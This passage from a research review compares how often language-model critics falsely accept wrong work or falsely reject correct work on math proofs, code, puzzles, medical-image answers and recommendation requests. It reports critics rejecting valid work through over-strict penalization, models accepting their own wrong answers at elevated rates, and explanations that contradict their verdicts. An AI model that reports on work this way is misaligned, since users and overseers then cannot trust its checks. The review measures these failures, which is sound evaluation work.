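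The one-flag rule, which rejects a solution if the critic flags any step, should lower false acceptances and raise false rejections. An incorrect solution in Hard2Verify has about five incorrect steps on average, and the critic needs to flag only one of them, while a correct solution is accepted only if no step is flagged. But false rejections rise less than the step-level rates suggest. GPT-5 wrongly flags 5.6% of correct steps, so if its errors were independent, it would reject about 41% of correct nine-step solutions. It rejected 14%. This is probably partly because most correct steps belong to solutions with an error elsewhere. If the 42 fully correct solutions are of average length, they contain only about 390 of the 1,080 correct steps. When GPT-5 flags a correct step in a flawed solution, the flag counts as a false rejection of the step but leads to the right verdict on the solution.

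The same rule has a stronger effect on process reward models, which are trained to score each step. Skywork-PRM-1.5B rejected 25% of correct steps and accepted 93% of incorrect ones, so its step verdicts were worse than guessing. It rejected 88% of correct whole solutions because a solution with many steps rarely passed without any step being flagged. Five of the six process reward models leaned toward accepting steps and rejecting whole solutions. Their whole-solution rates seem to rest on even fewer cases, since several of the percentages are consistent with 17 or 18 correct solutions.

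A critic can also reject an incorrect solution because of the wrong step. The balanced accuracies that Pandit and colleagues report for finding the first error imply that GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 incorrect solutions, but that the first step it flagged matched the annotators' first error in only 107. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 and matched the first error in 38. If a rejection counts only when the critic finds the first error, GPT-5 fails on 32% of incorrect solutions instead of 6%. Its false rejection rate is still 14%, so under this standard it leans toward false acceptance instead of false rejection. Finding the right error matters when a critic tells a generator what to fix, but not when it only filters out bad solutions.

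### University-level proofs and two kinds of false rejection

AdvancedMathBench differs from Hard2Verify in both its proofs and its standard of correctness. Kong and colleagues took problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying examinations, textbooks and a student contest, and had language models write the proofs. Experts read every proof to the end and classified each error as fatal if it broke the argument, or recoverable if it needed only a small correction, as a slip of notation does. Hard2Verify doesn't separate the two, so a critic that objects to small slips is more likely to be marked correct on Hard2Verify than on AdvancedMathBench.

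The proofs are also harder to judge than a random sample. Before the experts saw them, Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a mid-sized open model, check each proof several times, and dropped those that were trivial for it to judge. The error rates are therefore probably higher than a critic would have on everyday proofs, especially for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, because the selection favored proofs it was uncertain about.

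Kong and colleagues tested eleven critics, counting GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort as two critics, and averaged four runs of each. All eleven accepted invalid proofs more often than they rejected valid ones. The gap was 2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, which had high rates of both errors, and 58 points for Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted 62.1% of invalid proofs and rejected 3.6% of valid ones. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest false acceptance rates but rejected more than a fifth of the valid proofs.

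Kong and colleagues then sorted the false rejections by cause. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because of what they call over-strict penalization, which means treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs. Twelve of these were also due to over-strict penalization, and the other five came from a mismatch of interpretation, an error GPT-5.5 never made.

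An over-strict critic often gives too much weight to something that is really in the proof, so a clearer definition of an error might help. A critic that misreads the proof or the problem needs better comprehension. Some rejections counted as over-strict may also be correct, with the mistake in the expert's grade, as a hand review found for several critics on olympiad proofs.

The critics missed similar kinds of errors. Reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims, made up 66% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted and 61% of those that Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted. Structural errors, mostly arguments that were never completed, made up 22% and 24%. In a separate test of proof writing, only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures were structural errors, but it overlooked 25 such errors as a critic.

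Kong and colleagues also scored the critics more strictly, giving credit only when the reasons for a verdict agreed with the experts' analysis. A second language model made this comparison and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5's rate of rejecting invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had reasons that didn't match the experts' analysis. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell by only 3 points. It rejected few proofs, but usually for the right reasons.

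The critics lean toward acceptance on the benchmark overall, but on two small subsets some of the strongest rejected valid proofs at a higher rate than they accepted invalid ones. On 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues set aside to test their own critic, GPT-5.5 accepted 20.0% of the invalid proofs and rejected 36.8% of the valid ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 24.2% of the invalid proofs and rejected 35.0% of the valid ones. On 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 accepted at most 36% of the invalid proofs and rejected about 47% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still leaned toward acceptance on the doctoral-level problems, rejecting only 3.5% of the valid proofs.

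### Critics that reject most correct work

AceMath-7B-RM has the clearest lean toward rejection among the critics of ordinary mathematical solutions. It is a reward model, so it returns a score for use in training rather than a written critique. Gupta and Joshi report that it accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, citing El Mansouri's work on training with noisy rewards. The incorrect responses were made by deliberately corrupting correct ones. Critics tend to catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, so the false acceptance rate would probably be higher on a generator's own mistakes. This doesn't affect the 39.2%, which comes from correct responses. Both figures also depend on the cutoff score for acceptance, and lowering it would reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances.

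In ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou ask critics to judge proofs written in a minimal language for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each line applies a named rule to earlier lines, so a program can check the whole proof, and the correctness labels depend far less on human judgment than those of the other test sets. Half of the 300 proofs are correct, and the median length is 29 lines. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and errors were later planted in some of these. Four language models wrote the rest, and the errors in those are the models' own. The prompt describes the language in full. It includes instructions to ignore minor syntax errors and to report the line, type and nature of the first error whenever the critic rejects a proof.

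DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, so it must have rejected at least 141 of the 150 correct ones, a false rejection rate of at least 94%. Its verdicts were right 46% of the time, about what it would score if all nine proofs it accepted were incorrect. GPT-4o and Grok-3 also tended to reject proofs, and for all three models false rejections outnumbered all other errors combined. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected fewer proofs, 200, and was right on 60% of the 300. Since half the proofs were correct, this implies that it rejected about 57% of the correct proofs and accepted about 23% of the incorrect ones.

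Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that weaker models, when explaining these rejections, would report an error and then argue that it was not one. In one case GPT-4.1 objected to a correct use of a rule, then conceded in the same explanation that the rule requires only what the proof had already established. The answer format lists the verdict before the description, so a model that fills in the fields in that order commits to a rejection before it has worked out whether there is an error.

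Weak critics on this task erred in different directions. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of the proofs, so it must have accepted at least 102 of the 150 incorrect ones. Mistral's Magistral made false acceptances and false rejections about equally often. Among the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the right verdict on 97% of the proofs. Unlike DeepSeek-V3's errors, the few errors of the best models were more often false acceptances, although Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn that there were too few to support firm conclusions. DeepSeek-V3's extreme false rejection rate comes from one model from the end of 2024 on one unfamiliar notation, but it shows that a critic with almost no ability to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones can reject nearly all of them instead of accepting nearly all of them.

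### Short answers and olympiad grades

For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems with short final answers, Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model critic had 33.6% false acceptance and 16.2% false rejection. The figures come from a study by Cai on training with noisy rewards, and Gupta and Joshi give neither the model nor the prompt. In the same study, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500 and accepted no incorrect ones. For problems like these, where a rule can compare the answer with a reference, a language-model critic is worth using only if it handles cases that the rule can't.

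Olympiad grading usually allows partial credit, so a grader has to choose a mark rather than accept or reject a proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and planted errors meant to lower each one to a chosen mark between 0 and 7, under marking schemes from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. Two experts graded every solution. The models' marks can't be converted into false acceptance and false rejection rates, but their average bias, the model's mark minus the expert's, shows whether they mark too generously or too harshly.

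With a reference solution and the marking scheme in the prompt, 18 of the 20 models gave marks that were too high on average. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5's marks were 0.96 points too high and GPT-4o's were 3.06 points too high. Without this material, 11 of the 14 models tested gave marks that were too low. GPT-5's bias fell to −0.60, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning fell from +2.07 to −2.83. A few models erred in the same direction in both conditions, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose marks were too high, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning, whose marks were too low.

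The size of each model's bias is uncertain because the sample has only 48 solutions to six problems. An average bias can also hide errors in both directions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of almost zero without the reference material, yet its marks were off by 1.9 points on average. Still, the change of sign in so many models is hard to attribute to chance. A critic's bias on proofs, measured with a marking scheme, may therefore not carry over to settings without one.

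### What the balance depends on

A critic's error rates can depend as much on the test set as on the critic. At its highest reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b accepted 20.3% of the incorrect solutions in Hard2Verify and 61.3% of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. Its false rejection rate was 11.9% on Hard2Verify and 4.8% on AdvancedMathBench. The two test sets use different proofs, standards of correctness and prompts, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The prompts plausibly contribute, because Hard2Verify asks for a verdict on every step while AdvancedMathBench asks for one judgment on the proof.

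The false acceptance rate also depends on the generator's strength. Gupta and Joshi describe a critic without a reference answer whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% with a weak generator to 83% as the generator got stronger. The critic rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Both error rates can therefore rise together on problems that are hard for the critic, and an average over easy and hard problems can hide this.

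Hard2Verify shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators, were the easiest to catch for every critic that Pandit and colleagues compared, and errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest. As a critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the others', which looks like a bias toward its own work. But GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, so at least part of the effect is that those errors are subtle.

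On the doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs but also more valid ones. Proof-writing skill had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the share of invalid proofs rejected and −0.49 with the share of valid proofs accepted. Because of this tradeoff, proof-writing skill correlated only weakly with balanced F1 (0.21). However, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these problems and accepted far more invalid ones.

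On Hard2Verify, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also increased its balanced F1 on steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. If a critic already accepts most correct steps, a gain that large has to come mainly from catching more errors.

Training can shift a critic's balance between false acceptance and false rejection, deliberately or by accident, and the share of valid proofs in the training data can have a large effect. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B to check proofs and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs. Before training, it accepted 48.4% of invalid proofs and rejected 23.9% of valid ones. Training that rewarded correct verdicts with sound reasons changed these rates to 27.9% and 33.9%. Kong and colleagues then added more expert-annotated proofs, most of them invalid because they had been chosen for difficulty. This cut false acceptance to 20.2% but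 raised false rejection to 43.2%. After they added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples, false rejection fell to 18.6%, while false acceptance rose only to 23.0%.

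## Error rates on code, planning and other reasoning

Outside mathematics, critics vary in whether they falsely accept or falsely reject more often. Two recent studies that used GPT-4o as a critic of code reached opposite results. When GPT-4o judged written feedback on faulty student programs, it accepted at least 46.5% of the invalid comments and rejected at most 16.2% of the valid ones. When it judged short programs in one test set against a written requirement, it accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones.

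### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues began with 366 incorrect Python programs that students had submitted for 69 high-school assignments. For each program, a generator wrote feedback to help the student find and fix the mistakes, which could include several comments. Human experts labeled the comments from six generators and found 5,520 valid and 453 invalid. Of the invalid comments, 362 made an incorrect suggestion and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

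The standard for a valid comment was generous enough to include suggestions that only improved code quality and needless explanations of what the code does. Together these make up about 16% of the valid comments, so a critic with a stricter standard could easily have had a high false rejection rate.

Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as critics of comments on students' programs. Most had false rejection rates below 4% and false acceptance rates above 75%. The task is hard partly because a comment can be right about the bug and wrong about the fix. The critic has to work out what the student intended, what the program does instead, and whether the suggestion would fix the problem.

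Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the lowest false acceptance rate of the 14 models (46.5%) and the highest false rejection rate (16.2%). The limits for GPT-4o given above follow from these two extremes. Signal detection theory suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro tells valid from invalid feedback about as well as a typical critic, but rejects on much less evidence. A typical critic that accepted exactly 96% of valid comments and rejected exactly 25% of invalid ones would have a sensitivity d' of 1.08 and a criterion c of 1.21, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has a d' of 1.07 and a c of 0.45.

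Accuracy would rank the typical critic above Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at catching invalid comments. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the typical critic would be about 91% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 81.5%, while a critic that accepted every comment would be about 92.5% accurate. About four in five of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rejections would be of valid comments. Because neither critic is much use alone, Jain and colleagues let a small minority of critics veto a comment.

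About 9.7% of the critics' outputs had no usable label, mostly because a field was missing or did not match the original comment. That is more than the share of invalid comments, so the false acceptance rates could shift noticeably if verdicts were missing at different rates for valid and invalid comments.

### Programs judged against a written requirement

Jin and Chen tested critics on more than 700 programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, pairing a correct program with a buggy one for each task. The bugs in HumanEval were planted, and those in QuixBugs are known defects in classic algorithms. For MBPP, they rebuilt some of the buggy programs by joining a faulty opening to the rest of the correct solution. With the plain prompt, the critic saw the requirement and one program but no tests, and answered only yes or no.

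All five models leaned toward rejection on HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs and accepted 4 of the 164 buggy ones. The 95% Wilson intervals, 20% to 33% for false rejection and 1% to 6% for false acceptance, do not overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same two rates on HumanEval, but on MBPP it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B rejected 74.7%. QuixBugs, which has only 40 tasks, was the only benchmark where any model made the two errors at similar rates. Mistral Small 3.1 made each error 40% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 22.5% false acceptance and 25.0% false rejection.

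GPT-4o's rates on HumanEval give a d' of 2.61 and a c of −0.67, so it distinguished correct from incorrect programs well but tended to reject. Llama 3.1 8B has a d' of 1.14 and a c of −1.24 on MBPP. The typical critic of student feedback has a similar d' and a c of about the same size but the opposite sign.

Some false rejections may come from the labels. Jin and Chen point out that a reference solution may show only one of several behaviors that the requirement allows. If a critic reads an ambiguous requirement differently, its defensible verdict is counted as a false rejection. This may help explain why all five models rejected more correct programs in MBPP than in HumanEval, since most MBPP requirements are a single sentence and specify less.

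The rates may also be hard to reproduce. Jin and Chen also tested longer prompts, which usually raised false rejection further. With the longest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval programs in their comparison of prompts and 46.0% in a later experiment. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but GPT-4o's two error rates on HumanEval differ by much more.

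### The reasons models give for rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that accompanied false rejections, all from the two longer prompts because the plain prompt allowed no explanation. Of these, 48.2% claimed that the program's logic was wrong or incomplete, often without naming an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where "less than or equal to" belonged, and 11.7% misread the task. Complaints about style, speed and rounding were rare. Faulty logic was the most common reason given by every model.

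The models mostly based these rejections on functional faults that did not exist, whereas nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections of university proofs treated a harmless feature of the proof as a serious error. A clearer definition of an error would do little to stop a critic from finding that a working program returns the wrong result.

An explanation is weak evidence of why a model rejected a program, though. Both longer prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the model may be defending an answer it has already given. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. GPT-4o's own outputs contained 61 contradictions, and 93% of these were rejections whose explanation described the code as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash's outputs contained 147, and 88% were acceptances whose explanation described a fault.

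Correct rejections often came with the wrong diagnosis. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation matched the symptom, such as a wrong output, usually in more than 90% of cases. It matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and test set. In one example, a function that counts digits stopped its loop when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly identified that the function would return wrong counts, but attributed the error to missing logic instead of one wrong value. A developer who acts on such a diagnosis can make the wrong repair.

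### What could explain the opposite results

The critics in the two studies had to make different kinds of judgment. In Jain and colleagues' study, the student's program always has a bug, so a comment that reports a problem is right that one exists. The critic has to find what is wrong with a plausible remark about a real bug. Jin and Chen's critics had to decide whether there was a bug at all, and a model looking for faults in code can nearly always suggest one. The high share of vague claims about faulty logic is consistent with this explanation.

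The errors also came from different sources. Generators made the invalid comments while trying to give good feedback, whereas many of Jin and Chen's buggy programs contain planted faults, which critics usually catch more easily. This probably lowers the false acceptance rate on programs, but it can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because planted faults don't affect the results on correct programs. The gap is also much larger than the one in *RTLReviewBench*, where critics missed about three times as many natural bugs as planted ones.

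The share of correct work also differed, with about 92.5% of the comments valid but only half of the programs correct. This can't change either error rate directly, but it might do so indirectly if the critics judged all the comments on a program in one reply, since a critic that reads a list of mostly valid comments may approve the whole list. The problems with matching verdicts to comments suggest that the critics judged them this way.

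Finally, Jin and Chen's plain prompt allowed only a one-word answer, and a model that could reason in writing first might reject fewer correct programs. The reasoning model o3-mini made few errors of either kind on the Python programs in *FindTheFlaws*, which also had planted bugs. But *FindTheFlaws* used different programs and a different prompt, so this comparison can't show how much of the false rejection in Jin and Chen's study comes from the one-word answer. Neither code study varied these factors one at a time.

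### Puzzles and planning

False rejection can do the most damage when a model repeatedly corrects its own work. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested GPT-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, on puzzles and planning problems that a program can check exactly. The model is too old for the results to be a guide to current models, but the experiment shows how each kind of error affects a correction loop.

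There were four kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the task is to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph coloring, it is to color each point of a network so that no two connected points share a color. In Blocksworld, it is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones, such as "succumb" for an action.

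| Problem | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% of 3,071 | 20.7% of 1,029 |
| Graph coloring | 6.5% of 382 | 95.8% of 118 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% of 345 | 15.5% of 155 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% of 397 | 97.1% of 103 |

Blocksworld is the only problem on which GPT-4 did not lean toward rejection. Its false acceptance and false rejection rates there are too close to distinguish. They are also less reliable than the rates for the other problems, because the error counts imply that GPT-4 was right on 412 of the 500 plans (82.4%), but the reported accuracy is 71.8%.

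GPT-4's false rejection rate on Blocksworld plans rose from 15.5% to 97.1% when the same task was described in unfamiliar vocabulary. It could no longer follow the plans and rejected nearly all of them. On graph coloring, it could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It accepted 5 of the 118 correct colorings (4%) and 25 of the 382 incorrect ones (7%), and its criticisms mentioned connections that were not in the graph. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

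Stechly and colleagues tested the effect of these errors by running a loop on 100 problems of each kind. GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it. If it accepted the solution, the loop stopped. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in its context, for up to 15 rounds. A false rejection in this loop can lead GPT-4 to replace a correct solution with a worse one, and a critic that rejects nearly everything will usually use all 15 rounds.

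| Problem | One attempt | Loop with GPT-4 as critic | Loop with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The exact checker in the last column told GPT-4 only whether its solution was right or wrong. More detailed feedback made little difference on most problems. Asking the same question up to 25 times with no feedback, and keeping the first solution the checker approved, did better than the loop in the last column on every problem. The accuracy of the verdict therefore mattered more than the content of the criticism.

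Stechly and colleagues attribute most of the damage to false rejection, and the error rates on graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld support this. But false acceptance may have been just as harmful on the Game of 24. If GPT-4's errors were independent from round to round, a critic that accepts 10.4% of wrong expressions would accept at least one of 15 wrong attempts about 81% of the time.

Results on formal proofs suggest that the tendency to reject unfamiliar notation persisted after GPT-4 but can be overcome. In ProofGrid, DeepSeek-V3 rejected nearly every correct proof, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost always right.

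### Short answers with a reference

When the critic has a reference answer, the remaining errors seem to lean toward false acceptance. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models of up to 14 billion parameters as critics of answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the critics. In the quickest setting, the critic received the question, the reference and the answer, and had ten tokens, or a few words, for its verdict. The three best critics, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, each judged about 89% of the answers correctly, or slightly more.

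Laddha and colleagues report that roughly 60 to 65% of these three critics' errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. Converting this share into a false acceptance rate requires the proportion of answers that were correct. If Phi-4 had an error rate of 10.45%, 60% of its errors were acceptances, and half of the answers were correct, it would have accepted 12.5% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.4% of the correct ones. If 70% were correct, the two rates would be 21% and 6%. When 60% of the errors are acceptances, the false acceptance rate is higher than the false rejection rate whenever more than 40% of the answers are correct. The proportion was very likely above 40% here, since the two models that wrote the answers solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, the easiest of the eight question sets.

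Errors in the labels may explain part of this lean. On HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the three best critics all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%, whether they had ten tokens or 8,192. The critics had the reference answer and mostly needed to compare it with the answer given, so a shared problem seems a likelier explanation for the low scores than the one Laddha and colleagues give, which is that HellaSwag demands common sense. The program that supplied the labels searched each answer for a final choice and marked the answer incorrect if it could not find one. If such an answer was in fact correct, a critic that accepted it would be recorded as making a false acceptance. The critics' errors did overlap heavily, since a majority vote of the best three-model panel was only 0.06 points more accurate than Phi-4 alone.

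The top critics' false rejections occurred mostly on the competition mathematics questions, where they sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation, and on the general reasoning questions, where they misread answers that depended on context.

### Models that check their own answers about medical images

Outside code, the clearest bias toward acceptance appears on questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open vision-language models on five sets of these questions. Each model answered a question, then judged whether its answer was correct in a new conversation that included the image, the question and the answer. A separate language model labeled the answers by comparing them with the reference, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels.

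On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The published scores imply an average false rejection rate of about 16% overall, ranging from 12% to 20% depending on the question set. These rates correspond to a d' of about 0.4, so the models could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy was about 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

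Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56.2 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they grow quickly when the event is likely. The average error rates differ by a factor of about four and a half, and the odds calculated from those averages by about 13. The 56.2 comes from a statistical model of the individual verdicts, and is probably larger because the averages blend combinations with very different rates.

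The models were especially likely to accept their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a critic accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. When a model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, the new answer matched the wrong one or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases, so solving the problem again usually did not expose the mistake.

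The six models used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds of correction. Depending on the question set, between 67% and 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end and had the critic's approval, while at most 6% had become correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The loop failed because the critic accepted wrong answers, unlike GPT-4's loop on the puzzles, which failed mainly because of false rejections.

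Jin and colleagues then designed a stricter procedure. When a model accepts an answer, it produces a rival answer and looks for a visible feature that would distinguish the two. It then examines the image for that feature without seeing either answer, and keeps its acceptance only if the evidence supports the original. Average false acceptance fell from about 73% to 39.5% in this comparison. The published balanced accuracy implies that false rejection rose from about 16% to 38%, so most of the drop in false acceptance came from rejecting more answers of both kinds. Balanced accuracy rose by nearly 6 points, so the critics also got somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

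The high false acceptance rate may be partly specific to medical images. Five models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on samples of medical images than on samples of everyday images. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the medical subject matter causes the difference, and the questions may also differ in difficulty.

### Flaws that nobody asked the model to find

In all the studies so far, the prompt asks the critic for a verdict. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models notice a flaw without being asked for one. Its 4,623 test cases are requests for recommendations of films, news, books, products or local businesses, each with a flawed premise. For example, a user asks for a book with a font larger than 12 points when the catalog does not list font sizes. Recommending a book anyway is the closest equivalent to a false acceptance.

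Eleven models noticed 51.5% of the flaws on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview noticed the most, 60.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest, 19.1%. The models struggled most with requests that left out necessary information. Once a model noticed a flaw, it usually identified the cause correctly, so detection was the main weakness. Three language models scored the responses, and human annotators agreed with their combined scores 82.6% of the time.

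These figures are only indirect evidence about critics, because the flaws are in a user's request rather than a solution, and a helpful assistant may have reasons to answer an imperfect request. The 51.5% also comes only from flawed requests, so it doesn't measure how often the models would object to a sound one, or whether they lean toward accepting or objecting. It does suggest that a generator can't be relied on to report a faulty premise it builds on. Even GPT-5.5, a strong 2026 model, noticed only 59.6% of the flaws.

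### The rates side by side

The table lists each study's year, the critic's error rates, and whether the false acceptance or false rejection rate is higher. "Neither" means the two rates are equal or too close to distinguish. The rows for Stechly and colleagues describe a model from 2023.

| Study and test set | What the critic had to do | Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | Leans toward |
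|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (2025), student programs | Judge comments on faulty programs | Most of 14 models | over 75% | under 4% | accepting |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 16.2% | accepting |
| Jin and Chen (2026), HumanEval | Judge a program against a requirement, yes or no only | GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | rejecting |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | rejecting |
| | | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | rejecting |
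| | | Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 35.9% | rejecting |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | rejecting |
| The same, MBPP | The same | GPT-4o | 3.7% | 35.9% | rejecting |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 58.5% | rejecting |
| | | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 34.7% | rejecting |
| | | Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.3% | 60.9% | rejecting |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 74.7% | rejecting |
| The same, QuixBugs | The same | GPT-4o | about 10% | 35.0% | rejecting |
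| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 40.0% | rejecting |
| | | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.5% | 25.0% | neither |
| | | Mistral Small 3.1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | neither |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 52.5% | rejecting |
| Stechly and colleagues (2025), Game of 24 | Judge a proposed solution | GPT-4-0613 | 10.4% | 20.7% | rejecting |
| The same, graph coloring | The same | GPT-4-0613 | 6.5% | 95.8% | rejecting |
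| The same, Blocksworld | The same | GPT-4-0613 | 18.6% | 15.5% | neither |
| The same, Mystery Blocksworld | The same | GPT-4-0613 | 0.5% | 97.1% | rejecting |
| Laddha and colleagues (2026), eight question sets | Compare an answer with a reference, in ten tokens | Phi-4, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B | 60–65% of errors | 35–40% of errors | accepting, very probably |
| Jin and colleagues (2026), five medical image sets | Judge its own answer | Average of six models | 71.0% | about 16% | accepting |
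| *RPCBench* (2026), recommendation requests | Respond to a flawed request, with no instruction to check it | Average of 11 models | 48.5% of flaws missed | — | unknown |

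## Why most reports find more false acceptance than false rejection

Most of the critics described so far accept incorrect work more often than they reject correct work, although a sizeable minority do the opposite. The majority pattern has six common explanations. Several could hold at once, but each predicts something users can measure in their own critics.

### Rejecting requires finding a flaw

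A critic has to find an error to reject a solution for a good reason, but it can accept a solution just by finding nothing wrong. A critic that searches badly will therefore accept most solutions, correct or not. A better one will catch more errors and accept about as many correct solutions as before.

Pandit and colleagues' 23 critics of olympiad steps fit this prediction closely, and an older study of simpler answers found the same pattern. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had eleven language models and two text-matching rules mark answers to trivia questions against reference answers. The judges accepted fairly similar numbers of correct answers, but the number of wrong answers they rejected dropped quickly as the judges got worse.

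Signal detection theory describes this as a fixed rejection point with varying sensitivity (d'). A critic that rejects 5% of correct solutions will accept 74% of incorrect ones if its d' is 1, 36% if it is 2, 9% if it is 3 and 1% if it is 4. Its false acceptance rate is higher than its false rejection rate whenever its d' is below about 3.3, as it is for nearly all the mathematics critics in this report.

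If the difficulty lies in finding the flaw, critics should do worst when a solution leaves something out, because there is no false statement to notice. Three studies support this:

- In Thakur and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of the answer.
- *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 proofs on which its critic, gpt-oss-120b, disagreed with GPT-5.4. The critic was wrong on 13 of them. Ten of its errors were acceptances of proofs that skipped an important step, and three were false rejections. Errors that both models made would not appear in this count.
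- Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found that all the reasoning models they tested did poorly on solutions with an essential step removed. Human graders were close to chance on these too.

Sun and colleagues also found that critics often don't search for a flaw. They took sound solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted a step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with six graded examples in the prompt, and any grade below 3 counted as a rejection.

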